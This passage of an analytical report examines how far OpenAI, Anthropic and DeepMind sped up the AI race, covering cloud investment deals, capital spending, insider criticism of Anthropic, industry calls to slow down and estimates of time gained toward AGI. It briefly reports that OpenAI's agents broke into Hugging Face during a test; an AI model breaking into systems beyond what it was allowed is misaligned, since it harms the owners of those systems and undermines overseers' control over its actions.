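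But two of the three groups whose ambition impressed Scott were safety-motivated labs. He thought this ambition was driving the design of everything from chips to data centres. Without OpenAI, Microsoft would have had to develop a comparable ambition itself, and he had just explained how hard that was. The court also blacked out much of the email, and the missing parts may have given other reasons for the investment. The email shows that fear of Google could get Microsoft to spend a billion dollars on AI in 2019, but it is much weaker evidence that the same fear would have led to spending of $170 billion a year.

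### Meta's chips for video recommendation

Meta's capital spending rose from $19 billion in 2021 to $31 billion in 2022, almost entirely before ChatGPT was released. Part of this went on graphics processors that Meta ordered for Reels, its short videos. Zuckerberg told Patel that Facebook and Instagram had mostly ranked posts from people and pages a user followed, which meant choosing among thousands of items. Once Meta decided to recommend videos from strangers, he said, the number of candidates rose to hundreds of millions, and it needed far more computing power to train models that could choose well.

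When Zuckerberg doubled the order, he expected the extra chips to be useful for training large models of some kind, but he guessed that these would also be for recommending content. Investors were unhappy with Meta's spending at the time, and its shares were falling.

The order supports the view that other businesses would have paid for a large stock of AI chips. According to SemiAnalysis, Meta and Google used AI to improve their existing products gradually, which helped Meta's advertising recover after Apple restricted the tracking of iPhone users in 2021. That advertising revenue did not depend on demand for chatbots.

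But Meta did not use all its chips together. In April 2024 Zuckerberg expected the company to have about 350,000 graphics processors by the end of the year. Only two clusters, with 22,000 to 24,000 processors each, were for training its largest models, or about an eighth of the expected total. Meta used much of the rest to recommend posts and videos to its billions of users. Without ChatGPT, Meta would have had enough processors to train a model like GPT-4, but it would have had to take them from work that was already making money.

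### How money reaches the labs and comes back

A cloud company that invests in a lab can get much of the money back, because the lab spends it, along with its own revenue, on renting the company's computing power. The lab signs contracts for years ahead, so the cloud company can report a larger backlog, meaning contracted revenue it has not yet earned. The backlog helps persuade shareholders that new data centres will pay for themselves. The cloud company may also sell the lab's models to its own customers and keep a fee.

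The table gives the main investments and the labs' commitments in return.

| Investor | Lab | Amount invested | Stake | Lab's cloud commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | OpenAI | About $13 billion promised by 2025 | About 27 per cent in October 2025 | $250 billion |
| Amazon | Anthropic | About $18 billion | 14.6 per cent | At least $110 billion by April 2036 |
| Google | Anthropic | About $33 billion | 13.4 per cent | At least $121.3 billion by July 2033 |
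| Microsoft | Anthropic | Up to $5 billion promised in November 2025 | Not stated | At least $44.9 billion by June 2033 |

Microsoft's 27 per cent stake in OpenAI dates from OpenAI's restructuring, and later sales of new shares have probably reduced it. Amazon's and Google's stakes are as of 19 November 2026, when Anthropic went public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to Lichtenberg's *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (2026). Neither company's Anthropic shares carry votes. Amazon also holds notes that it could convert into more shares, raising its stake to as much as 23.6 per cent. Microsoft's promise to Anthropic appears in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

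*Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic's minimum payments to three cloud companies total $276 billion, about 31 per cent of the $895 billion it has committed to computing and infrastructure. Anthropic owes these minimums whether or not it uses the computing power, but it can leave the contracts if a supplier seriously breaks them. The cloud companies get the money only as they deliver the capacity.

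Amazon and Google are paying for only part of their own sales to Anthropic, so critics who call such deals circular are only partly right. The two companies have invested about $51 billion and will get back at least $231 billion, so most of the money has to come from elsewhere. Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, of which it spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure. Outside customers are therefore paying for a large part of the data centres. But about 44 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through the cloud companies' own marketplaces, so the lab depends on them for access to customers as well as for chips.

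The investors have also made large profits on paper. Amazon reported gains of $62.9 billion on private investments in those nine months, mostly from Anthropic. Such gains raise reported profits, but a company can spend them on data centres only if it sells the shares or borrows against them.

### How much of the cloud companies' future revenue depends on the labs

AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) adds up all the signed contracts for AI computing power that it could find. The largest buyers are OpenAI, with $730 billion, and Anthropic, with $672 billion. Microsoft is third with $71 billion. Among the sellers, Oracle has about $300 billion in contracts, all from OpenAI. Microsoft has about as much, mostly from OpenAI, and Amazon has $248 billion from the two labs together.

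The 89 per cent figure overstates the labs' share of demand for AI chips. It covers only contracts, so it leaves out much of what the largest companies use, since Google trains Gemini in its own data centres and Meta builds most of its data centres itself. It also includes the full value of contracts that set only an upper limit.

The labs' contracts are better measured as a share of a cloud company's whole backlog, meaning the future revenue it has under contract. Amazon's cloud backlog was about $578 billion at the end of September 2026, and Anthropic's minimum payments alone made up about 19 per cent of it. If the backlog includes everything AIStockWire counts, OpenAI and Anthropic together account for about 43 per cent. Microsoft said in January 2026 that OpenAI accounted for about 45 per cent of its $625 billion backlog. By these figures, two customers that barely mattered to the cloud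 companies before 2020 now account for nearly half of Amazon's and Microsoft's backlogs.

This is good evidence of what would happen if the labs closed today. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle would have to find other users for an enormous amount of equipment, and they would surely postpone some construction. The evidence is weaker for a world in which the labs had never existed, because their researchers might have worked at Google or Microsoft, where the same training runs would have appeared as internal costs instead of contracts.

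In late 2024, while renegotiating its exclusive relationship with OpenAI, Microsoft slowed its building of data centres and gave up some leases. It sped up again soon afterwards, but OpenAI was already looking elsewhere, and Oracle agreed to supply it with far more computing power than Oracle had ever owned. This is only one case, but it suggests that one backer could replace another once demand for AI was obvious and several companies were willing to pay for it. Finding the first backer in 2019 was probably harder.

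### Whether another product would have started the boom

The strongest argument that the companies would have invested anyway is how much they already had in place before ChatGPT. Google had been using AI chips it designed itself since 2015. Search and YouTube had made it the largest capital spender of the four for several years, and its advertising revenue could pay for more. Amazon and Microsoft had cloud businesses that needed data centres in any case. All four companies could see that machine learning improved their products.

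Alphabet's accounts suggest that technology and money alone were not enough to make Google build much larger data centres. From 2018 to 2021, Google had the transformer, BERT, Meena, its own chips and plenty of cash, but Alphabet's annual capital spending stayed between $22 billion and $25 billion, and fell in both 2019 and 2020. John Dinsdale of Synergy Research Group told CIO Dive that capital spending and new data-centre capacity had both "ballooned" since ChatGPT's launch. The timing alone does not prove that ChatGPT caused the increase, but Google's "code red" and the formation of Meta's generative AI group fit that explanation.

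ChatGPT showed the companies that a very large number of people wanted to use a language model, which research papers could not show. Within a few months, many were paying $20 a month for a better version. ChatGPT also threatened Google's search business. Once one company had responded, the others had a reason to follow whether or not they were sure of the demand. Sundar Pichai has said that for Google "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting". If every company thinks this way, any product that gets one of them to invest more could start a boom.

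Several products might have prompted large technology companies to invest. The image generators of 2022 influenced Meta's plans, but they threatened no business as large as Google Search and appealed mainly to people who wanted pictures. Character, Shazeer and De Freitas's chatbot company, was popular as entertainment, so it might have started a smaller boom or shown a competitor that a more useful assistant was worth building. Programming assistants were the most obvious source of revenue, since companies would pay for them, but the best-known one, GitHub Copilot, ran on an OpenAI model.

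If Google would have taken one to three years longer to release a popular chatbot, and one of these other products could have come first, the spending boom seems more likely to have been delayed by one or two years than by much longer. This is a guess, because it depends on how convincing a less capable product would have been. Models might also have been weaker without the labs, in which case the first popular chatbot could have disappointed users and made investors more cautious, just as Galactica's failure made Meta more cautious.

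A short delay can look like a large difference in spending. Suppose the boom had started one year later and then followed the same course. The four companies would have spent $416 billion in 2026, as they did in 2025, instead of about $730 billion. One could say that the labs were responsible for more than $300 billion of spending in one year, or that they brought the boom forward by a year. The second description is closer to what matters for AGI, but a later boom might not have followed the same course. It could have grown faster because better chips and more published research would have been available from the start, although chip factories take years to expand and would have had fewer orders in the meantime.

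### Spending and expected returns

By 2026 the companies could no longer easily pay for this growth from their profits. Epoch AI analysed data up to early 2026 and found that capital spending by the four companies and Oracle was growing by about 70 per cent a year, while the cash from their operations was growing by only 23 per cent. It calculated that spending would equal operating cash around the third quarter. According to Fitzgerald, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta, but not Microsoft, spent more on capital investment in that quarter than their operations brought in.

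Investors have become nervous. Fortune (2026) reported that Microsoft's shares had fallen 21 per cent in the year to late July 2026 because of fears that it was falling behind in AI despite its spending. On 8 October, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was close to $50 billion, lower than the circulating figure of about $70 billion. Most of the difference came from how investors had counted sales through cloud partners. Even so, *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) notes that shares in the cloud company CoreWeave fell by 8 per cent that day and Oracle's by 6 per cent. On 30 October, companies in the Nasdaq 100 index lost more than $1 trillion in value, partly because of worries about capital spending and partly because the chipmaker Intel issued a poor forecast.

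These falls show how much of the spending depends on revenue that investors expect but have not yet seen. One report about OpenAI's sales would matter little to a company that needed data centres mainly for its existing cloud and advertising customers. The companies have not cut back so far, and all four told investors in October to expect higher spending in 2027. Fitzgerald thinks their combined spending could reach a trillion dollars.

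Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on AI over five years, and argues that the labs have to outpace their competitors to earn a profit on it. If they fall short, investment could drop sharply. S&P Global describes a typical investment cycle in which companies build until new projects no longer earn more than they cost to finance, then invest less for some time. A boom that the labs brought forward could also end sooner, and a long slump would cancel some of the time gained.

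## What insiders say about Anthropic's effect on the race

DeepMind and OpenAI helped start the race, and Anthropic joined it later. When Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, OpenAI had already built GPT-3 with Microsoft's backing, and Google was enlarging its chatbots. Spending figures and model counts are little help in judging whether a third strong developer made the others go faster, because OpenAI and Google were growing quickly anyway. Most of the evidence comes from people who have worked at Anthropic.

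### The case for working at the frontier

In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic wrote that a major reason for its existence was that safety research needs frontier models. It argued that some of the most serious dangers might appear only in systems close to human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models. Researchers also need to see how a method's results change as models grow. If very large models turned out to be dangerous, only experiments on such models could provide convincing evidence.

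Anthropic admitted that it faced a difficult trade-off. Its research might speed up "the deployment of dangerous technologies", but too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying models far behind the frontier. As a compromise, it aimed to build capable models without helping or exciting its competitors. It generally did not publish research that made models more capable, because it did "not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress".

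Anthropic also held back its own chatbot. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, five to eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and decided to use it for safety research. By March 2023 the company had begun to offer Claude to customers, on the grounds that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

Anthropic's decision not to release Claude at once is the clearest case of one of the three labs slowing the race. An earlier release might have started the rush that followed ChatGPT several months sooner, although a chatbot from a little-known start-up might also have attracted little notice. But the decision could delay the rush only until OpenAI was ready to release ChatGPT. Whether one company moves quickly or holds back makes little difference if a competitor will soon do the same thing anyway.

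In *Anthropic*, his notes on the 2023 statement, Matuschak found the statement unpersuasive because it did not discuss anyone's incentives. He wrote that the founders, investors and employees would all have strong reasons to speed up, and that Anthropic needed to explain why they would resist. The statement also did not discuss how Anthropic's actions would affect other labs.

### From near the frontier to the front

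Some early backers had understood that Anthropic would release only models weaker than the best already available. Employees have since described this as a priority at the time rather than a promise. The practice ended in March 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and said it beat GPT-4 on most common tests.

In 2023 Anthropic also planned to commit publicly to developing models beyond a certain level only if it could meet safety standards. It later pledged to halt development if it could not control the risks, but has since removed that pledge, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026).

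Shaya Zarkesh, who joined Anthropic in October 2024 and later led a research infrastructure team, writes in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026) that Anthropic was at first unsure whether to work on making models more capable at all. It then decided to stay near the frontier without speeding it up. Eventually it came to think it desirable to push towards recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI. He attributes the change to sincere belief. People who think their company is more likely than its competitors to do good have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes compromises on safety easier to justify.

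### Zarkesh's three charges

Zarkesh published his letter in November 2026, about three months after he resigned. He believes Anthropic has "significantly accelerated the AI race" by pushing the frontier itself, speeding up Chinese developers through distillation, and pressing OpenAI and Google to focus on self-improving AI.

The direct effect of Anthropic's own models is probably the smallest. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If so, another company would soon have matched each new Claude, and the best available model would have arrived months later at most without Anthropic. There might have been no delay when a competitor was already ahead, as in the invented example in which OpenAI reaches the milestone first.

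The American security agencies say Chinese companies distilled GPT and Gemini as well as Claude. Without Claude, the companies would have had fewer good examples to learn from, particularly of programming and other work Claude has been strong at, but they could still have distilled its rivals. Faster followers also bring AGI forward only if they make the leaders hurry or eventually take the lead.

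The pressure on OpenAI and Google could matter much more, because it could affect everything those companies do. It is also the hardest of the three to check, because it depends on what managers there would have decided without Anthropic. Zarkesh knows what Anthropic was building, and he has had hundreds of conversations since he left, many with employees of other labs, so he is better informed about this than most. Still, OpenAI and Google would have gained from automating AI research whoever else was doing it, and they already had reason to fear each other. A third competitor probably added to the pressure, but less than the second one did.

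Amodei (2026) supports this point in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field" and says that Anthropic has tried for years to manage this tension. His admission is better evidence than the same statement from a critic because it weakens his own case. But neither he nor Zarkesh estimates how large the acceleration is.

Zarkesh is more worried about cooperation than about speed. He argues that Anthropic justifies its work at the frontier by its distrust of everyone else there, which gives the company a reason to keep thinking badly of Altman, OpenAI and China. EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026) reports that he now considers his former view of Altman "far too cynical". He also thinks a company cannot easily lead others by example once it has alienated them.

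He also credits Anthropic with publishing valuable safety research, setting precedents for openness and working with politicians on regulation. He adds that it more recently let outside evaluators work inside the company, moved many researchers to safety and delayed a pretraining run. His conclusion that this does not outweigh the harm is a judgement about risk, so someone could accept everything he says about speed and still disagree with it.

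### Coxon and the founders' earlier work

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after three years of pretraining research there and at OpenAI. He wrote in a thread that drew more than 115 million views that the two companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He thought many people at OpenAI had not absorbed what was at stake, while people at Anthropic understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed nobody else would act responsibly.

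In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, Nolan (2026) reports that two of Anthropic's senior safety researchers partly agreed with him in public. Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe. Samuel Marks wrote that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Three people inside or just outside the company gave similar accounts, so it is fairly safe to conclude that many at Anthropic see themselves as racing for these reasons. The accounts don't show how fast OpenAI would have gone without Anthropic.

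Coxon had spent only four months at Anthropic. He told Axios' *Scoop* that he had not seen it compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but that he worried about what pressure would lead to later. He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, which makes it hard to accuse him of acting for money. He still owns shares in OpenAI, but he criticised that company at least as harshly.

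Other critics think the founders did most of the damage before Anthropic existed. One argued in 2025 that they had been "moderate accelerationists" from the start. At OpenAI they led the work on GPT-3, published scaling laws that showed everyone how to build larger models, and helped develop RLHF, which made the models useful enough to sell. Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on all ten thousand chips that Microsoft was about to supply, while some colleagues preferred to scale up gradually. He reasoned that a large lead would give OpenAI time to make its models safe. The critic guessed that OpenAI had brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years, and that the founders had removed most of the obstacles to it.

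Anthropic itself says that members of its founding team led the GPT-3 project, so the facts are largely undisputed. But that work came before Anthropic existed, so it doesn't show the company's own effect on the race. Without Anthropic, GPT-3 would have appeared on the same day, and the founders might have stayed at OpenAI and helped it move faster. Anthropic may have slowed the field for its first year or two by dividing a leading team and not releasing Claude. The criticism applies most strongly to the founders' decision to work on very large models at all.

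Current and former employees both have motives that may bias their views of Anthropic. Someone who has spent years there for altruistic reasons will find it painful to think that the work did harm, as Zarkesh says he did. Many employees also have a financial stake in the company. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that it raised $81 billion when it went public. People who have left have a reason to believe that they were right to leave. These motives favor opposite views on whether Anthropic does good, but both favor the view that what it does matters a great deal, so insiders on both sides may overestimate its effect on the race.

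### The defence

Anthropic's defenders say critics should compare it with OpenAI and Google, rather than with no AI company at all. Without Anthropic, they argue, those two would have been the only companies at the frontier, perhaps with less testing by outside organisations, fewer published experiments on how models misbehave and less pressure for regulation. On this view, Anthropic could have sped up AI somewhat and still made the world safer.

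Amodei calls the mechanism a "race to the top". He says many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. Managers at OpenAI or Google could confirm or deny this. Amodei sees only that the competitors changed, so he may be crediting recruits with changes that had other causes, such as public criticism or new laws.

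Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is running two races, one to superintelligence and one to the top on safety, and draws its competitors into both. He thinks the second doesn't make up for the first, because he considers even Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate. He also points out that a company can set an example from second place. Amodei accepts this, though he says it works less well.

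A commenter on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) explains why Anthropic might reasonably refuse to stop alone. Suppose the chance of a good outcome is 80 per cent if Anthropic builds superintelligence first and 60 per cent if someone else does. Stopping then looks like a mistake. But this argument omits Anthropic's effect on speed. If Anthropic has a one-in-three chance of being first, its presence raises the overall chance of a good outcome from 60 to about 67 per cent. If its presence also makes every developer rush, and this lowers the chance of a good outcome by ten points whoever is first, the overall chance is about 57 per cent, which is worse than the 60 per cent without Anthropic. The percentages are invented, but they illustrate how a fairly small added risk from haste can cancel a large advantage in care.

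### The calls to slow down in September 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs signed a letter asking for tools to slow down automated AI development. That month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. On 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the break-in and the speed of AI-assisted research had convinced him that companies must slow the rate at which models improve. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

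He proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have, which Anthropic promised to do at once. Next, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, with their governments' help. Finally, those governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the heads of the other leading American labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Musk wrote "Dario is right", Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing, and Hassabis called the direction correct. The sceptics included David Sacks, a former Trump official, who dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they did not, the call for a slowdown was a bid for favourable regulation or an election trick.

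Anthropic's commercial position makes such suspicion natural, but Amodei's concern about AI is older than his financial interest in it. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei was calling for a slower race while his company was winning it and preparing to sell shares. Alexander (2026) shows in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that Amodei was already discussing the danger of superintelligence in 2013, when he did not work in technology, and warning of an arms race between developers in 2017. That year he hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of labs to OpenAI's leaders. Hedley recalls that Greg Brockman kept asking how they would raise money and win. Amodei's financial interest could still affect which rules he prefers.

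In November Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). It also began a trial in which it waits 14 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one, though Amodei suggests that the law should require 60 to 90 days. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had reached a natural gap between training runs, but the staff transfers are harder to explain that way. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 per cent on the news.

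Six weeks is a small fraction of the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for. He also thinks American companies can safely slow down only by as much as their lead over China, which he puts at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks many years are needed and concludes that an international agreement is probably needed too. If Anthropic's models have helped Chinese developers catch up, as Zarkesh believes, the models have also reduced the time available for slowing down.

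It is uncertain whether other leaders would have come to back a slower pace. All four men who did had founded or co-founded DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, and most had worried about AI for a decade or more. Executives without that history might have treated the Hugging Face attack as an ordinary security failure. They would also have employed fewer people inclined to sign the July letter. But the four spoke less than two months before an election, when data centres were unpopular and politicians were calling for a ban. Any industry in that position might have offered to restrain itself. OpenAI had begun training a much more powerful model only two weeks earlier.

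These leaders probably made a joint call to slow down more likely, given how advanced the race was by September 2026. But they had distrusted one another for years, and that distrust had led to the founding of two of the companies. Leaders who had never feared AI might have been slower to see a reason to stop, but they might also have taken longer to get AI to such an advanced stage.

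## Estimates of how much time the labs removed

Amodei and Zarkesh give no number for Anthropic's effect, but a few people have tried to estimate OpenAI's, mostly in online arguments in the months after ChatGPT's launch. These estimates range from one week to seven years. All are informed guesses, and much of the disagreement comes from people imagining different things removed from history and estimating the dates of different events.

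### A chatbot without OpenAI

The largest estimate comes from the discussion under *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety*. The commenter who described the two toy worlds guessed that without OpenAI, something with ChatGPT's abilities would have appeared 3 to 7 years later. The commenter was imagining a world without OpenAI's decisions to scale GPT-2 up into GPT-3 and to invest in RLHF, and thought that few organisations were in a position to try either and even fewer would have done so soon. The commenter called the figure "just my eyeballing" and asked for better-informed estimates.

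The commenter chose ChatGPT as the milestone to date because its release was when the world realized what AI could do. Building a much larger language model had been an unusual bet until then, but it became the obvious thing to try. The commenter therefore did not expect it to take another three years to get from a first ChatGPT to a model as impressive as GPT-4. On this view, nearly all the delay comes before the first popular chatbot.

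Another participant thought that Google and others were "probably only ~6 months away" from releases of their own. That estimate was for a world where OpenAI did not release ChatGPT and GPT-4 in quick succession with Microsoft's help, but where GPT-3 and everything Google had learned from it still existed. The participant still thought the releases had probably brought AGI closer, but suggested in their favour that a slower series of products might have let the public get used to each one without ever becoming alarmed.

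The lower end of the first estimate fits the historical record fairly well. An outside developer might have built a model like GPT-3 one or two years late, and Google might then have taken one to three years longer than OpenAI to release a chatbot. If those delays add up, the total is two to five years. Seven years is harder to defend, because Google had built Meena before GPT-3 came out, and Böhm's group was already training a language system on human ratings in 2019. Six months looks too short, since Google had put off releasing its chatbot several times and changed its mind only in an emergency.

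The thread also includes a forecast that Google had a 50 per cent chance of having a competitor to ChatGPT before 2024 and a 90 per cent chance before 2025. Bard was already open to the public, so the forecaster presumably meant something better, and Google announced Gemini in December 2023. The forecast and Gemini's timing are weak evidence of how fast Google would have moved without OpenAI, because by then Google was trying to catch up with it.

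### ChatGPT as $10 billion of investment

In January 2023, while arguing about RLHF, Paul Christiano and Oliver Habryka tried to estimate the effect of ChatGPT's release alone. ChatGPT had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation, so Habryka began by proposing to treat the release as equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in making AI more capable, on top of whatever GPT-3 had already caused.

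Christiano found this unreasonable. He doubted that ChatGPT's reception had added $10 billion even to OpenAI's valuation, let alone to investment in the company, because investors were also paying for GPT-4, the image generator DALL-E and the programming model Codex. He also thought ChatGPT had such an impact because people had badly underestimated language models, and that they would have realized this eventually, probably by the release of GPT-4. He suggested asking how much investment ChatGPT had brought forward, and by how long.

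He then asked Habryka how much the world was investing in AI. Habryka guessed $200 billion to $500 billion a year, with about $100 billion going to new companies and most of the rest spent inside companies such as Google and Microsoft. He used this to check his own figure. He reasoned that investment might vary by about 50 per cent from year to year, and that perhaps half of that variation depended on which products succeeded. Product success would then account for $50 billion to $125 billion of the variation. For his figure to be right, ChatGPT would have to account for 8 to 20 per cent of that amount, which seemed believable for the most successful AI product so far.

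This settled much of the argument, because Christiano had not realised how broadly Habryka was defining AI investment. Under that definition, an extra $10 billion was an increase of only 2 to 5 per cent, which he was happy to accept. He guessed that a rise of this size would bring AGI forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only one year. Allowing for ChatGPT's other effects, he put the expected delay from not releasing it at one to four weeks.

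Habryka himself estimated 8 to 16 weeks. He thought the money that followed ChatGPT would go towards AGI much more directly than most AI investment, so each dollar would speed up AGI about three to five times as much. He also expected this money to attract further investment, and he gave some weight to the possibility that ChatGPT had changed the race far more than anyone could yet see. Even a 10 per cent chance of a one-year effect would add about five weeks to the average.

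Neither man thought the weeks were the most important effect. Christiano suspected that the number of people who would enter the field mattered more. Habryka worried most about Microsoft and Google, which he considered less careful than the existing AGI labs and powerful enough to make regulation harder. Another participant replied that large companies sometimes welcome regulation because they can afford the costs better than smaller competitors.

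### A formula for the time gained

Neither Christiano nor Habryka showed how to get from a percentage of investment to a number of weeks. The following simple model is not theirs, but it gives similar answers:

time gained = e × ln(1 + x) / g

Here x is the fraction by which investment rises, ln is the natural logarithm and g is the yearly growth rate of investment, compounded continuously, so if g is 0.5, investment grows by about 65 per cent a year. The response of progress to investment, e, is the share of progress that comes from growing investment. The rest comes from changes that would have happened on schedule anyway, such as cheaper chips.

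If investment is 5 per cent higher, it reaches a given level ln(1.05) / 0.5 = 0.098 years, or about five weeks, earlier. If investment drove all progress, AGI would come five weeks sooner. If it drives only 40 per cent of progress, AGI comes about two weeks sooner, or a little under one week sooner if the increase in investment is 2 per cent. These last two estimates are close to Christiano's guess of one to two weeks.

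| Extra investment (x) | Growth rate (g) | Response (e) | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 weeks |
| 5 per cent | 0.5 | 0.4 | 2 weeks |
| 5 per cent | 0.26 (30 per cent a year) | 0.4 | 4 weeks |
| 5 per cent | 0.5 | 0.8 | 4 weeks |
| 25 per cent | 0.5 | 0.4 | 9 weeks |
| 100 per cent | 0.5 | 0.4 | 29 weeks |
| 900 per cent | 0.5 | 0.4 | 96 weeks |

Extra money saves more time when investment is growing slowly, because investment would otherwise have taken longer to reach the same level. A small increase saves little time when investment is already growing fast.

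Habryka's multiplier explains part of the gap between the two men's estimates. If each dollar that followed ChatGPT counts as three to five dollars, a 5 per cent increase in investment has the effect of a 15 to 25 per cent increase, and the formula gives 6 to 9 weeks. His full range of 8 to 16 weeks would require ChatGPT to raise effective investment by 21 to 47 per cent. The rest must come from the further investment he expected ChatGPT to attract and from the small chance of a very large effect.

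The answer also depends on how much the world was investing. One participant in the exchange thought Habryka's total was much too high. If four big companies each invested $50 billion, paid salaries of $300,000 and spent two dollars on equipment for every dollar of pay, each would employ about 55,000 people on AI. The participant guessed that the major companies were investing closer to $50 billion in total. If that had been the world's entire investment, Habryka's $10 billion would have increased it by 20 per cent, and the formula would give almost eight weeks.

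The value of 0.4 for e is plausible, but nobody has measured e. Compute accounts for about three-fifths of recent progress by the rough calculation from Epoch AI's figures, and some of the growth in compute comes from cheaper chips rather than more spending. But money also pays for researchers and experiments, which improve methods.

### How the guesses look after the boom

An increase of 2 to 5 per cent now looks far too small. The four largest technology companies plan capital spending in 2026 that is 1.7 times what it would have been if it had grown by 30 per cent a year after 2022, and 3.3 times what it would have been at 10 per cent a year. If the whole difference were due to ChatGPT, the formula would give a gain of five months to almost a year with the original values of g and e. That estimate may be too low, because spending on AI has risen faster than total capital spending. But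 even a tenfold increase would give a gain of less than two years, because the gain grows with the logarithm of the increase.

But Christiano's estimate of weeks could still be right, even though the boom was much larger than either man assumed. He was removing only ChatGPT's release, so OpenAI would still have had GPT-4. If GPT-4 had set off the same boom when OpenAI released it in March 2023, all the spending that followed would have happened about 15 weeks later. With e at 0.4, that would have delayed AGI by about six weeks, which falls between the two men's ranges. The size of the boom doesn't affect this result, because the same boom happens in both histories.

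The estimate rises if GPT-4 would not have had the same effect. OpenAI might have offered it only to programmers and paying companies, as it did with GPT-3, and the public might have paid little attention. If that had delayed the boom by one or two years, the gain would be about five to ten months by the same reasoning. Christiano's estimate therefore depends heavily on his belief that people were about to discover what language models could do anyway.

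### Weeks for a launch, years for a strategy

The table shows what each estimate removes from history and the event it dates. The last two rows come from people whose accounts of Google and of Anthropic's founders appear earlier in this report.

| Who made the estimate | What they removed | What they dated | Delay without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2023 | ChatGPT's release | AGI | 1 to 4 weeks |
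| Habryka, 2023 | ChatGPT's release | AGI | 8 to 16 weeks |
| A commenter on *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* | OpenAI's releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4 | Releases by Google and others | About 6 months |
| Another commenter there | OpenAI's bets on GPT-3 and RLHF | A system like ChatGPT | 3 to 7 years |
| Sundar Pichai, 2025 | ChatGPT's release | Google's own chatbot | Perhaps a few months |
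| A critic of Anthropic's founders, 2025 | The founders' work at OpenAI | A product like ChatGPT | At least a few years |

Someone could consistently believe both that ChatGPT's release brought AGI forward by three weeks and that OpenAI's whole strategy brought chatbots forward by three years. By November 2022 OpenAI had a model that many people would want to use, and other companies had read how it built GPT-3. Delaying the model's release by a few months would have changed almost none of that, but if OpenAI hadn't decided to build GPT-3, there might have been nothing to release. Habryka himself thought that the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 had increased AI investment more than the release of ChatGPT had.

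The estimates also date different events. A three-year delay in the first chatbot would delay AGI by less than three years if cheaper chips and better methods helped a late starter catch up.

None of these figures applies to DeepMind. An estimate for DeepMind would depend mostly on whether OpenAI would have been founded without it. If not, the estimate has to include the effect of everything OpenAI did, which would probably be much larger than the effect of DeepMind's own language models.

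Critics sometimes use a much larger number, twelve years, but it measures a change in forecasts, not how much the labs sped up AI. In early 2023 Alexander, in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, reported that the forecasting site Metaculus had moved its expected date for superintelligence from about 2043 to 2031 within a year. He called this "burning timeline", since it left safety researchers eight years instead of twenty, although he thought the forecasters had probably overreacted. The change combines two effects of ChatGPT, which sped up AI and also showed people how far it had already come. Even if AGI had always been due in 2031, an impressive chatbot would still have led forecasters to abandon 2043.

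### Whether the lost years would have been useful

Some people who accept that OpenAI removed several years deny that this did much harm, because they think useful safety research could begin only once language models existed. The participant who made this argument in the May 2023 thread pointed out that much of the earlier research assumed an advanced AI would work like an ordinary computer program and carry out its goal literally. The Outcome Pump, a well-known thought experiment from that research, is a machine that brings about whatever its owner asks for, often in a disastrous way. A language model in control of such a machine would probably understand what the owner meant. Language models also gave researchers something to experiment on, and let them look inside a neural network to try to work out what it is doing.

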